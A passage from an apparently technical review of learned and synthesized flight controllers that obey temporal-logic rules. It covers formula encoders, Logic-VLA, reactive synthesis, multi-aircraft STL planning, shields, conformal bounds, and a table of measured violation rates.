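Vaezipoor and colleagues turn the formula into numbers by first representing it as a syntax graph, in which each operator and proposition is a node that points to the operator containing it. For the directive, the top node is "and", the nodes below it are "weak until", "eventually" and "always", and the propositions are at the bottom. A graph neural network then updates the nodes in rounds. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with those of the nodes directly below it. After enough rounds, the top node's numbers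 reflect the whole formula, and the policy receives them together with its observations.

Each training episode uses a new random formula. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false". The directive as written would be a poor training formula because `G ¬inR` can become "false" but never "true", so a flight that reached H safely would receive no reward. Replacing the last two clauses with `¬inR U atH`, which lifts the ban on arrival at H, fixes this.

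The two test environments were a grid of letters and a robot on a walled plane with eight coloured zones. One family of tasks, in which the policy had to reach some letters while avoiding others, contained over 970 million formulas, so nearly every test formula was new to the policy. The average reward was 0.98 both on new formulas of the same size as in training and on formulas nested six deep instead of three. It fell to 0.57 on formulas with three parallel parts instead of two. Running out of time scores 0, so between 57% and 79% of those runs succeeded. A policy with a recurrent memory that received the original formula without rewriting scored 0.32, −0.03 and −0.35 on the same three tests.

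LTL2Action therefore generalizes to longer formulas over a fixed list of propositions. It can follow a directive about area R if "inside R" was on the list during training and the policy can observe where R is. It cannot follow a directive that uses a new kind of proposition, such as "within 500 feet of the tanker", although Vaezipoor and colleagues include preliminary experiments on this. They also assume that detectors never make mistakes.

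Vaezipoor and colleagues argue that the simpler design of giving a policy only its next goal fails when the first step limits the later ones. In their example, two rooms have doors that lock on entry. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. A policy told only to reach blue, without knowing whether red or green comes next, picks the wrong room half the time. Similarly, the nearest gap in a ridge might lead into a valley that area R cuts off from H.

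### Turning the automaton into a list of goals

A policy trained on whole formulas must learn what "until" means by trial and error. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead uses standard software to translate each new formula into an automaton when it arrives. A search then lists the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula and turns each path into a sequence of pairs. Each pair specifies what must become true next and what must not happen before it does. One sequence for the directive starts with "pass the ridge, without entering R and without being low before the ridge" and continues with "reach H, without entering R".

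The policy trains only on random sequences of this kind, never on formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for doing something forbidden along the way. When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, a second network estimates the value of each sequence and the policy follows the one with the highest estimate. If the formula accepts either of two holding points, for example, the choice can reflect which one is closer to a prohibited area.

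Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complicated formulas, with five trained policies per method and 500 runs per policy. The table gives success rates averaged over the formulas in each environment. GCRL-LTL is an earlier method that learns to reach one proposition at a time and chains these skills.

| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid | 5 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
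| Robot among coloured zones | 6 | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| Plane with overlapping regions | 5 | 59% | 58% | 97% |

LTL2Action solved almost all of its coloured-zone tasks in its own paper, but those tasks came from the same family as its training formulas. Its worse performance here suggests that how well a policy generalizes to unseen formulas depends heavily on which ones the tester picks. DeepLTL also handles patrols such as `G F atH`, which LTL2Action can't.

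DeepLTL discounts every step. Its designers know that this can lower the probability of satisfying the formula, but they accept a slightly lower success rate in exchange for shorter routes. That may be right for a delivery robot, but a commander might well refuse it for a prohibited area, because it is how discounting came to favour the riskier route to H in the discounting example.

The lists of combinations to avoid can become long. The directive's four propositions have 16 combinations of true and false, ten of which break the directive before the ridge. Each further proposition doubles the number of combinations. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) replace such a list with the shortest equivalent formula, here `inR ∨ (¬high ∧ ¬past)`, and encode that. They argue that earlier encodings perform worst when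 many propositions can be true at once, which is normal for an aircraft.

None of this work involves flight. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test these methods in one environment or a narrow range of them, and offer 19 environment variants for comparing the methods. Some variants have regions that move, as weather or other traffic would, but the robots drive, walk or reach.

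### Formulas with time windows

Every method in this lineage so far uses LTL, so none can accept a time limit such as "within five minutes". *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) extends the syntax graph to STL. Each node also records the start and end of its time window and, for a region, its position and size.

TeLoGraF learns by imitation instead of trial and error. Meng and Fan generated formulas from four templates: reach one goal, reach some of several goals, reach goals in a fixed order, and reach certain goals only after others. Each template also included obstacles to avoid. For each of five simulated systems, they used 40,000 formulas and had conventional planners produce two trajectories that satisfied each formula. The model learned to reproduce these trajectories by flow matching, a technique that starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a trajectory.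 Training happens only once and took 6 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

In testing, the model produced 1,024 trajectories for each formula and kept the one with the highest robustness. On a simulated car, the satisfaction rate was 97% for formulas from the training set and 45% for new formulas from the same four templates. For more than half of the new formulas, then, none of the 1,024 trajectories complied. The model satisfied most new formulas with a single goal, and most of the failures came from the other three templates.

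Another test repeated clauses within formulas, as in "A and B and B", which leaves their meaning unchanged. Satisfaction fell as the repetitions increased, but it fell less for the graph encoder than for encoders that read the formula as a sequence of symbols. A policy could therefore fly worse if a commander stated the altitude floor twice for emphasis.

Meng and Fan acknowledge that the method has no guarantees, performs worse on complex or unfamiliar formulas, and needs a safety filter or backup policy before deployment. But because it produces a full trajectory in advance, software can check the plan against the formula before the aircraft moves and reject it if no attempt passes. Wind or a tracking error could still make the flight violate a formula that the plan satisfied.

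### Logic-VLA

Wang and colleagues give an STL formula to a policy that already takes images and plain English as input. They start from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network trained on large collections of images, text and robot demonstrations. About 2 billion of its weights process images and text, and about 300 million produce the actions by flow matching.

The base policy was first trained to follow written instructions, without any temporal-logic formulas. Its training data were 3,000 collision-free flights, recorded in a simulator with a model of a small commercial quadcopter in ten randomized warehouses. The flights covered six instructions, each to reach certain regions in order. The policy receives one camera view from the drone and one of the whole room, and outputs a series of positions.

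The formulas came from 90 templates that combine "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" over limits on the drone's x, y and z coordinates. One such formula might be `G[0, 10 s] (z ≥ 2) ∧ F[0, 30 s] (x ≥ 5)`. A monitor computed the robustness of the recorded flights for each formula and kept the clear cases. This gave 8,886 examples of flights that satisfied a formula and 13,494 matched pairs. The two flights in each pair had the same instruction, warehouse and formula and nearly the same starting point, but only one satisfied the formula.

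The encoder uses TeLoGraF's syntax graph, except that the graph describes only the rule and not the positions of objects, which the policy has to find in the camera images. Wang and colleagues first trained the encoder to predict a recorded flight's robustness from the formula and the trajectory, which pushes the encoder to distinguish `z ≥ 2` from `z ≥ 3`. They then trained the policy in two stages.

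In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to copy the satisfying flights, given the formula they satisfy. The training data contains no flights that violate the formula, so it gives the policy no direct evidence of which details of a satisfying flight matter to the formula.

The second stage, preference training, supplies that evidence through the matched pairs. Let L⁺ be the policy's average error in reproducing the satisfying flight's actions and L⁻ the same for the violating flight. L⁺ref and L⁻ref are the errors of a frozen copy of the policy from the end of stage one. The preference margin is

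`Δ = β · ( (L⁺ref − L⁺) − (L⁻ref − L⁻) )`

where β sets the scale. Training moves Δ towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible, which limits how far the policy drifts from what it already knew. The errors are averages over several parts of the flight, because a formula judges the flight as a whole.

Suppose both of the frozen copy's errors are 0.50. If training lowers L⁺ to 0.45 and raises L⁻ to 0.60, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If L⁺ instead rises to 0.60 and L⁻ to 0.75, the bracket is still −0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15, but the policy has become worse at reproducing the flight it should copy. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever L⁺ exceeds the frozen copy's error.

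### Results

Wang and colleagues ran three tests: 60 cases with formulas from training, 99 with familiar templates but new numbers, and 56 from three templates they had held back. Each case consisted of an instruction, a formula and a warehouse, and the drone flew it ten times. The first figure in each cell is the formula's satisfaction rate, and the second is the share of flights that completed the written task.

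| Method | Seen formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no formula | 41.3%, 90.5% | 50.0%, 93.9% | 56.8%, 89.3% |
| Supervised stage only | 61.7%, 87.2% | 59.5%, 91.2% | 64.5%, 85.2% |
| Supervised, plus robustness reward | 76.2%, 68.5% | 71.1%, 75.9% | 77.5%, 68.6% |
| The same, with double weight on robustness | 78.8%, 45.0% | 72.1%, 47.4% | 81.8%, 42.0% |
| Logic-VLA, both stages | 82.0%, 89.0% | 74.8%, 92.2% | 82.0%, 87.5% |

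The base policy satisfied about half the formulas without receiving them, so many of the rules required little beyond ordinary flight. Logic-VLA beat that baseline by 40.7 points on seen formulas and by about 25 on each kind of new formula, and its task success fell by at most 1.8 points. It satisfied formulas with new structures more often than formulas with new numbers, probably because those with new structures were easier, as the base policy also did better on them.

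Adding robustness to the training objective improved compliance almost as much as Logic-VLA did, but made the policy much worse at its task. The double-weight version had an average robustness of 2.33 on seen formulas, against 0.81 for Logic-VLA, yet it broke the rules slightly more often. It stayed further inside the limits than required, and so reached the regions in the instruction less often.

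Wang and colleagues report how often flights satisfied the formula and how often they completed the task, but not how often they did both. The two rates do put bounds on that share. On new numbers, between 67.0% and 74.8% of Logic-VLA's flights did both. For the double-weight version, the range is 19.5% to 47.4%.

The satisfaction rates are less precise than they look, because ten flights of the same case are not independent tests. On the 60 seen cases, the margin of error around 82.0% would be about 3 points if the flights were independent, and about 10 if all ten flights of a case tended to succeed or fail together. The 0.2-point lead over the double-weight version on new structures could therefore easily be chance, but the 45.5-point lead in task success is clearly too large for that. When a rule had new numbers, one flight in four broke it, and the worst missed a limit by 3.79 in the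 simulator's units of position.

After the supervised stage, the policy satisfied 46.7% of seen formulas without the encoder's preliminary training and 61.7% with it. On formulas with new numbers, the figures were 53.0% and 59.5%. Wang and colleagues also removed the encoder and put the formula into the written instruction as text, keeping both training stages. That version satisfied 66.5% of seen formulas, against 82.0% with the encoder, and 70.1% of formulas with new numbers, against 74.8%. The encoder's advantage was therefore large only on formulas from training, and the 4.7-point gap on new numbers could be chance.

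### From a warehouse to a directive in flight

The evidence for Logic-VLA comes only from simulation, and the simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, which leaves out most of what makes an aircraft hard to control. The rules covered only position, not speed, distance to other traffic or events such as a radio call. The encoder also has no "until" operator. The ban on area R could be written as limits on x and y, and holding point H as a box, but the encoder does not accept the altitude floor that ends at the ridge.

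Each formula stayed the same from take-off to landing, so the tests don't show what happens when a rule arrives mid-flight. The policy plans 40 actions at a time and carries out ten a second, so a new formula could take up to four seconds to have any effect. That delay is minor for a five-minute deadline but serious for an order to turn away from traffic.

Memory is a bigger difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe the policy's inputs as the observation, the instruction and the formula, with no clock or record of progress. An aircraft 200 seconds into the directive would still receive "within 300 seconds". Rewriting the formula during the flight, as LTL2Action does, would help. After 200 seconds, `F[0, 300 s] atH` would become `F[0, 100 s] atH`. Nobody has reported trying this with Logic-VLA.

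Wang and colleagues also assume that the formula never conflicts with the written instruction, so their tests can't show which of the two the policy would follow if it had to reach a region inside a prohibited one.

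## Can a rule be enforced without relying on what the policy learned?

Every method described so far trains a policy to follow rules and then lets it fly unchecked. Policies trained this way still broke their rules on some test flights. To rely less on training, engineers can compute a controller directly from the formula, which is called synthesis, or keep the learned policy and check each action before the aircraft carries it out. Both approaches need a model of how the aircraft and its surroundings can behave, and any guarantee holds only if that model is right.

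### Synthesis as a game

A controller can't choose what its sensors will detect. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, therefore treat synthesis as a game between a robot and its environment. Their examples are simulated robots that search a floor plan or herd animals. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the map into cells and give each one a proposition, such as "the robot is in cell 7". Add propositions for what the sensors detect and for actions that the robot can switch on or off, such as a camera.
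2. Write a formula of the form `assumptions → requirements`. The assumptions limit what the environment can do, and the requirements are the mission.
3. Solve the game. At each step the environment chooses any sensor readings that the assumptions allow, and the robot then chooses its move. If the robot can meet the requirements whatever the environment chooses, the algorithm extracts an automaton with a response to every allowed reading. Otherwise it reports that no controller exists, a case that a later section takes up.
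4. Link each move in the automaton to a simple controller that drives the robot from anywhere in one cell into the next without entering any other.

The assumptions often decide whether a controller exists. Suppose that a mission requires photographs taken inside area R, that range control can activate the area at any time, and that the aircraft must never be inside while it is active. No controller can guarantee both requirements, because range control could activate R just after the aircraft enters. If the designer adds the assumptions that range control always gives two minutes' warning and that the aircraft can leave within two minutes, a controller can meet both by entering only when there is no warning and leaving as soon as one arrives.

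The guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, but not in others. If R becomes active without a warning, the automaton usually has no valid transition left, and Kress-Gazit's software stops with an error. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stand still at that point as a ground robot can, so it would need a separate fallback.

The formula is an implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so a controller can also satisfy it by making an assumption fail. If the designer assumes that the radio frequency repeatedly becomes free, a synthesized controller could satisfy the formula by transmitting continuously. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is satisfied when the robot itself prevents the environment from reaching its goals.

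They assume perfect sensors and a fully known map. If the radio receiver missed both the warning and the activation, the automaton would not respond, and the aircraft would keep taking photographs in an active area. They also model the robot as a point that moves at whatever velocity the controller commands. They note that the method extends to more complicated vehicles given suitable cells and controllers, which are harder to supply for complex dynamics. An aeroplane, for example, would need cells large enough to turn in.

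Computing time depends mainly on the number of states. For LTL in general, the size of the problem grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a restricted fragment, GR(1), for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states. This fragment excludes `F G atH`, and it has no clock, so a five-minute limit would need a counter. Each yes-or-no proposition can double the number of states. Their herding example has 35 regions, three kinds of animal and three tools, so at most 35 × 8 × 8 = 2,240 states. Ten more yes-or-no sensors could raise that to 2.3 million, and the upper bound on computing time by a factor of about a billion. On a 2009 desktop computer, an automaton with a few hundred states took seconds to compute and one with 50,000 states took about an hour.

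### Optimizing the paths of several aircraft

An automaton of cells does not represent bank angles, speed limits or arrival times. Başpınar, Balakrishnan and Koyuncu (2019) account for them in *Mission Planning and Control of Multi-Aircraft Systems With Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* by computing complete trajectories from a signal temporal logic (STL) formula. Their main examples use simulated Boeing 737-800s under one central planner.

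Başpınar and colleagues describe each aircraft's path as a smooth curve in space and time, defined by a limited number of control points. The equations of motion then give the speed, heading, bank angle and climb angle directly from the curve, without a step-by-step simulation of the flight. This property is called differential flatness. Thrust and mass also depend on the fuel burned, so the software calculates them afterwards. Fly-by-Logic, an earlier planner for drone fleets, treats the three axes of motion separately, which Başpınar and colleagues argue makes it unsuitable for fixed-wing aircraft.

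The next step is to turn the formula into linear inequalities, because fast software exists for problems of that kind. "And" just adds more inequalities. "Or" needs binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. An aircraft is outside a rectangular area R if it is beyond the western, eastern, southern or northern side, which becomes

`μᵢ ≥ −M·bᵢ for each side i, and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ 3`

Here μᵢ is the distance beyond side i, bᵢ is a binary variable and M is a large number. If bᵢ is 1, the inequality for side i has no effect. At most three of the four bᵢ can be 1, so the aircraft must be beyond at least one side.

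A solver then looks for control points that satisfy all the constraints at once. This is mixed-integer linear programming, and the computation it requires grows with the number of binary variables. Checking one aircraft against one area every five seconds for five minutes takes 61 samples and 244 variables. If keeping two aircraft apart also takes four variables per sample, five aircraft (10 pairs) need 2,440 variables for separation and twenty aircraft (190 pairs) need 46,360.

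The inequalities apply only at the sample times. To cover the moments in between, Başpınar and colleagues add a buffer equal to the most that a quantity can change between samples, using the result by Fainekos and Pappas from the first section. If samples are five seconds apart, two aircraft flying towards each other at 250 knots each can get about 0.7 nautical miles closer between samples, so a separation rule of 3 nautical miles would become 3.7 at the sample times.

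In the approach-control scenario, five aircraft visit three regions at set times and line up with the runway while staying at least 3 nautical miles apart. One aircraft has speed limits 10 metres a second lower than the rest. Setting up the problem took about 1.8 seconds and solving it about 3.9. In another scenario, 20 aircraft had to reach a target region while avoiding obstacles and each other. The solver found a plan that satisfied the formula, but when it also had to maximise robustness, it found no solution within a feasible time.

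The aircraft are guaranteed to satisfy the formula if they fly the planned trajectories, but the printed equations of motion have no term for wind. A steady 30-knot wind moves an uncorrected aircraft 1 nautical mile in two minutes. Neighbouring aircraft drift by a similar amount, so they may stay separated, but they may not keep their required arrival times or distance from area R. A wrong starting position has a similar effect. The plan also contains no responses to events, unlike Kress-Gazit's automaton, so any unexpected event requires solving the problem again. That takes about six seconds for five aircraft, and at 250 knots each one covers about 0.4 nautical miles in that time.

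### How a shield works

Neither of these methods works for a policy that flies from camera images, because nobody can write the model they would need. A shield checks a policy's proposed actions against a specification and replaces those that would make a violation possible, which takes a much smaller model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced a method for computing shields from temporal logic, points out that a shield depends only on the specification, a model of the environment, and the inputs and outputs it monitors. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the policy and keep the shield.

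An invented model of the ban on area R can illustrate the three parts of the calculation. An aircraft flies towards R at 120 knots, and its policy makes a decision every 30 seconds. In that time, flying straight brings the aircraft 1.0 nautical mile closer to R. Turning away brings it 0.6 nautical miles closer but leaves it heading away from R, after which it can always stay clear. Wind can add up to 0.2 nautical miles to either distance.

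The procedure first marks every state that breaks the rule, here every position inside R. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. The unmarked states are those from which the aircraft can always comply, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) calls this set the winning region. In flight, the procedure blocks any action that could take the aircraft out of that set.

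| Distance from R | Straight ahead, worst case | Turn away, worst case | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 nautical miles | 1.0 | 1.4 | Either |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Turn only |
| 1.0 | 0.2 inside R | 0.2 | Turn only |
| 0.8 | 0.4 inside R | On the boundary | Nothing is safe |

At 0.8 nautical miles the aircraft hasn't broken the rule, but the shield can no longer guarantee that it won't, so the shield already forbids flying straight at 2.0 nautical miles. A program that blocked only actions leading directly into R would allow it.

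To enforce the altitude floor, the shield must also track the automaton's state, so that it stops blocking descents after the ridge. A single calculation must also cover both rules. If an aircraft can lose 100 feet in a hard turn, then at 1.0 nautical mile from R, at 3,050 feet and not yet past the ridge, it can obey either rule but perhaps not both. With separate shields, the one for R would allow only a hard turn, which the one for the altitude floor would block. A joint shield would have turned the aircraft earlier.

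The computation required again depends on the number of states. A grid of 0.2 nautical miles over an area of 20 by 20 has 10,000 positions. With 36 headings, 50 altitudes and two automaton states, that makes 36 million combinations. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes how checking every state in advance leads to long calculations, heavy memory use and slow look-ups. It instead analyses only the states that the system could reach soon, while the system is running. It tests this approach on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

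### Why "never enter" is easier than "arrive by"

A shield for area R only has to ensure that the aircraft always has a way out, and it needs an accurate model only near the boundary. Far from R, the shield doesn't restrict the policy. `F atH` (eventually reach H) is a liveness rule, so a shield has no actions to block unless the model includes fuel.

In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) analyse a filter that covers whole temporal-logic formulas. Let Q(h, a) be the best robustness the aircraft can still achieve after flying the history h and taking action a now. The filter passes the policy's action if its Q is zero or more, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. They prove that if the specification can be satisfied at the start, it can still be satisfied after every filtered action.

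A filter that only checks whether arrival is still possible does not guarantee arrival. In one counterexample, a system can move to state 0 or state 1 at every step, and the rule is to reach state 1 eventually. State 1 can always be reached from state 0, so Q equals 1 for both actions, and a policy that stays at 0 forever passes the filter every time. An aircraft that circled outside H forever would also pass.

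The filter guarantees satisfaction if the formula contains no "until", or if every "until" has a time limit, as So and colleagues prove. "Eventually" counts as an "until" here, so the guarantee covers `F[0, 300 s] atH` but not `F atH`. The altitude floor, `high W past`, also satisfies the theorem's more general condition, because a flight that stays compliant at every step complies as a whole.

A deadline therefore makes arrival enforceable, but it adds the remaining time to the state. With a clock of 300 one-second steps, the 36 million combinations above become almost 11 billion. The model also has to be accurate over the whole route to H. An aircraft 6 nautical miles from H needs 180 seconds at 120 knots in still air and 225 seconds against a 24-knot headwind. If the model includes the headwind, the shield must send the aircraft straight to H when 225 seconds remain, which leaves the policy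 almost no choices. Otherwise the shield intervenes 45 seconds later, and the aircraft may arrive late.

So and colleagues tested their filter on a Crazyflie, a tiny quadcopter. The drone had to reach a worksite within 50 time steps, keep returning to places with wood and a saw, collect a key before going through a door, and avoid obstacles. The learned policy tried only to reach the worksite. With no filter, or with one that enforced only obstacle avoidance, the drone crashed or got trapped. With a filter for the full specification, it met all the requirements. In a simulation with two agents on a grid, a filter that enforced obstacle avoidance and spacing kept both agents safe but left them deadlocked.

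This is a hardware demonstration with no reported success rate. The rule that the drone must keep returning has no time limit, so the guarantee for bounded formulas does not cover the specification used in the flight. The model is a grid in which each action has one known result, and a separate low-level controller flew the drone from one cell centre to the next. If the model were wrong, or the camera placed the drone in the wrong cell, Q would be wrong and the filter would pass actions that it should block.

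### Conformal prediction and an F-16 simulation

Few real systems have a known worst case such as "wind adds at most 0.2 nautical miles". Conformal prediction instead uses a bound measured from data. It works with any program that makes predictions, for example of the aircraft's next airspeed. If the program's 90th smallest error on 99 recorded cases not used to fit it is 4 feet a second, the next true airspeed will be within 4 feet a second of its prediction with a probability of at least 90%.

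A user chooses an acceptable miss rate δ, and the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable. This means that the new case must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) puts such a bound in a shield for a simulated F-16. A PPO policy sets the throttle to hold a commanded airspeed of 500 feet a second. The specification requires the airspeed to be within 5% of the target for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute flight. The simulator updates only the airspeed and engine power and keeps everything else fixed in straight and level flight. The F-16's instability, which partly motivates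 the study, therefore has no effect in these tests.

They compared three arrangements:

- the policy alone;
- a "rule-based STL shield", which only limits how fast the throttle can change and never refers to the formula;
- a conformal shield, which predicts the next airspeed with a simple linear equation, adds the conformal interval, looks six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead and chooses a throttle setting with a positive worst-case robustness if there is one.

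Beirami and Islam trained the policy only under normal conditions, then tested it in four scenarios, each with a tighter rule and larger disturbances than the one before. The most severe scenario combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed during the flight. Each entry in the table is the satisfaction rate over 20 flights.

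| Scenario | Rule | Policy alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within 5% for 10 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | Within 4% for 8 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | Within 3% for 6 seconds | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | Within 2% for 5 seconds | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the strong scenario, these rates are 12 flights out of 20 with the policy alone, 15 with the rate limit and 19 with the conformal shield. The gap between the conformal shield and the policy alone is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between the two shields could easily be. Even with 19 successes in 20, the conformal shield's true success rate could be as low as about 75%. Both shields also slowed the aircraft's response. When the target airspeed changed from 500 to 450 feet a second under normal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone,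 4.7 with the rate limit and 6.3 with the conformal shield.

Beirami and Islam overstate their result when they call it a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions. They calibrated the interval on flights under normal conditions, and the strong scenario is designed to break exchangeability. The method can widen the interval for changed conditions, but they describe this step as optional and don't report using it. They also set δ to 0.30, so even under normal conditions the interval may miss the next airspeed 30% of the time. If misses were independent, the airspeed would stay within its interval for all six look-ahead steps only about 12% of the time.

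It is also unclear how much the conformal interval contributed, because the study includes no shield that looks ahead without one. In the text, the shield applies the "most permissive" safe throttle, an undefined term, but in the printed formula it applies the throttle with the largest margin. A shield that followed the printed formula would itself be a controller, and the learned policy would have little influence on the flight.

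### Shields with wrong models and wrong detectors

The invented shield for area R shows how small errors get through. Suppose an engineer computed it for still air. It would let the aircraft fly straight ahead when it is 1.8 nautical miles from R, because 30 seconds later, at 0.8, the aircraft could still turn in time. With a 24-knot tailwind, the aircraft is at 0.6 instead, and its turn ends 0.2 nautical miles inside R, even though the shield made both decisions as designed.

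*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the fixed model as a key limitation of existing shields. When the real environment departs from that model, a shield may also block useful actions or stop the system from ever finishing its task. The paper's method expresses assumptions about the environment as formulas, detects when one fails, automatically rewrites the specification and computes a new shield. Because detection comes after an assumption has failed, the method helps more with a persistent wind than with the first gust.

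A wrong position has much the same effect as a wrong wind. If the position source places the aircraft 0.4 nautical miles too far from R, an aircraft 1.8 nautical miles away appears to be 2.2 away, where the shield allows either action. In the worst case, the aircraft ends up 0.2 nautical miles inside R while its instruments show it 0.2 outside.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the neural network that estimates the system's state from images, so that the network returns a set of possible states. The shield allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. If the possible distances run from 1.8 to 2.6 nautical miles and flying straight is unsafe at one end of that range, the aircraft must turn. The paper describes this guarantee as local, and the probability applies to each prediction. With a 95% guarantee and ten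 decisions in five minutes, the chance that all ten sets contain the true position is about 60% if misses are independent, and could be as low as 50%. A miss doesn't always lead to a violation, but a commander would probably expect "95%" to refer to the whole flight.

Filtering can itself break exchangeability. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) warns that changing how the system is controlled can invalidate a conformal guarantee unless the method corrects for the change. For example, an engineer might calibrate the position estimates on flights that rarely came within 5 nautical miles of R, but a shield matters most on flights that come within 2.

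### Steering a policy learned from pilots

*Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) uses 111 days of position reports from flights at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has no control tower. Pilots there are expected to follow a standard traffic pattern. They fly parallel to the runway, opposite to the landing direction (downwind), turn towards the runway's extended centreline (base), and turn again to descend to the runway (final). Pilots deviate from this pattern, so a policy that copies them learns the deviations too.

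The policy receives the last 11 seconds of flight and a goal, and predicts the next 20 seconds. In training, a second network tried to tell its flights from the pilots', which pushed the policy towards more realistic ones. Aloor and colleagues wrote the landing pattern as

`F (downwind ∧ F (base ∧ F G final))`

where each proposition means that the aircraft is in the corresponding region. This has the loophole that Humphrey and colleagues pointed out for waypoints, so an aircraft may cut across the final leg before flying the pattern.

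The formula affects the flight through Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of manoeuvres before each decision. There are 30 manoeuvres to choose from, which combine two speeds, climbs or descents of 500 feet a minute, and various turns. At each simulated step, the search follows the manoeuvre a with the highest

`Q(s, a) + c₁ · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) + c₂ · H(s, a)`

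Q is the average value found so far, based on a map of where pilots usually fly, and P is the probability the learned policy assigns to the manoeuvre. N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried manoeuvre a from that state. H is the average robustness of the simulated flights that began with that manoeuvre.

Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times and c₁ and c₂ are both 1. Cutting the corner has Q = 0.5, P = 0.7, 9 visits and H = −0.2, so it scores 0.5 + 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.58. Continuing downwind has Q = 0.4, P = 0.2, 7 visits and H = 0.3, so it scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.80. Without H, cutting the corner would score higher, 0.78 to 0.50. The weight c₂ sets how much the rule counts against the pilots' habits, so the rule works as a preference, like a penalty in a reward. The aircraft then picks its manoeuvre at random, in proportion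 to how often the search tried each one, and nothing blocks a manoeuvre that breaks the rule.

They tested 100 random start-goal pairs in their own simulator, with and without the robustness term. The first figure is the share of flights that reached their goal, and the second is an average robustness score, scaled so that higher is better.

| Learned policy | Search without the rule | Search with the rule |
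|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Copying with a goal and a second network | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8 |

With the rule, the better policy reached its goal on 80% to 100% of take-offs, depending on the direction of departure, but on only 30% to 80% of landings. Each figure comes from roughly a dozen flights.

The improvement is large, but part of it has little to do with obeying rules. For take-offs, the formula is "eventually reach the goal region", so adding it directs the search toward the goal. Without it, only one flight in ten reached a goal region. A flight can also reach the goal without flying the pattern, and Aloor and colleagues don't report how often flights satisfied the formula. They state that the method gives no guarantee and still needs testing in a high-fidelity simulator and in flight. Their model ignores wind, which pilots correct for on every leg of a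 traffic pattern, and a position error would affect both the policy and the robustness score. Unlike a shield, the search needs no list of safe states, so it can handle a long formula on an ordinary small computer.

### Keeping the policy close to a tested controller

If a controller already follows the rule, a policy can learn to make small changes to its commands. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023) first add random disturbances to such a controller's commands and test whether it still complies. They then train a policy that can change the commands only within the limits of those disturbances, and test it in the same way. Their rule specifies which way a small ground robot must turn when it might come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

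The guarantee comes from sampling. If N randomly chosen runs all comply, the confidence that at least a share 1 − ε of all runs would comply is

`1 − (1 − ε)^N`

With 50 compliant runs and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 92.3%. The formula doesn't require a model of the robot's motion or a particular kind of policy.

The guarantee from Krasowski and colleagues limited the policy to 0.002 metres a second in speed and 0.01 radians a second in turning, which left it little to do. The average score, which rewards reaching the goal quickly, rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. The calculation also assumes that the test runs come from the same conditions as later use, so tests in a simulator with no wind or with perfect position data support no claim about flights in wind or with imperfect position data. Krasowski and colleagues also ran the policy on real robots, but they computed the guarantee in simulation.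 By the same formula, a claim of 99.9% compliance with 95% confidence needs about 3,000 test flights without a violation.

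## How often do learned policies violate their specifications?

In simulation, learned flight policies have violated their specifications on 0% to 100% of test flights. The table gives results from five studies. Violations include flights that broke no prohibition but never reached their goal.

| Study and simulated aircraft | Specification | Test flights | Violation rate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
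| Wang and colleagues, quadcopter | Limits on position within time windows, with numbers not seen in training | 990 | 25.2% | No |
| Meng and colleagues, quadcopter | Ten formulas about regions, deadlines and obstacles | About 36,000 | 13.5% | No |
| Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, quadcopter | Stay out of one region until reaching another, then reach a third | 80 | 2.5% | Learned estimate of the safety margin |
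| Zeitler and colleagues, two aircraft | Both keep visiting a target and stay separated | Probably 100 per policy | 0% (PPO), 100% (SAC) | No |
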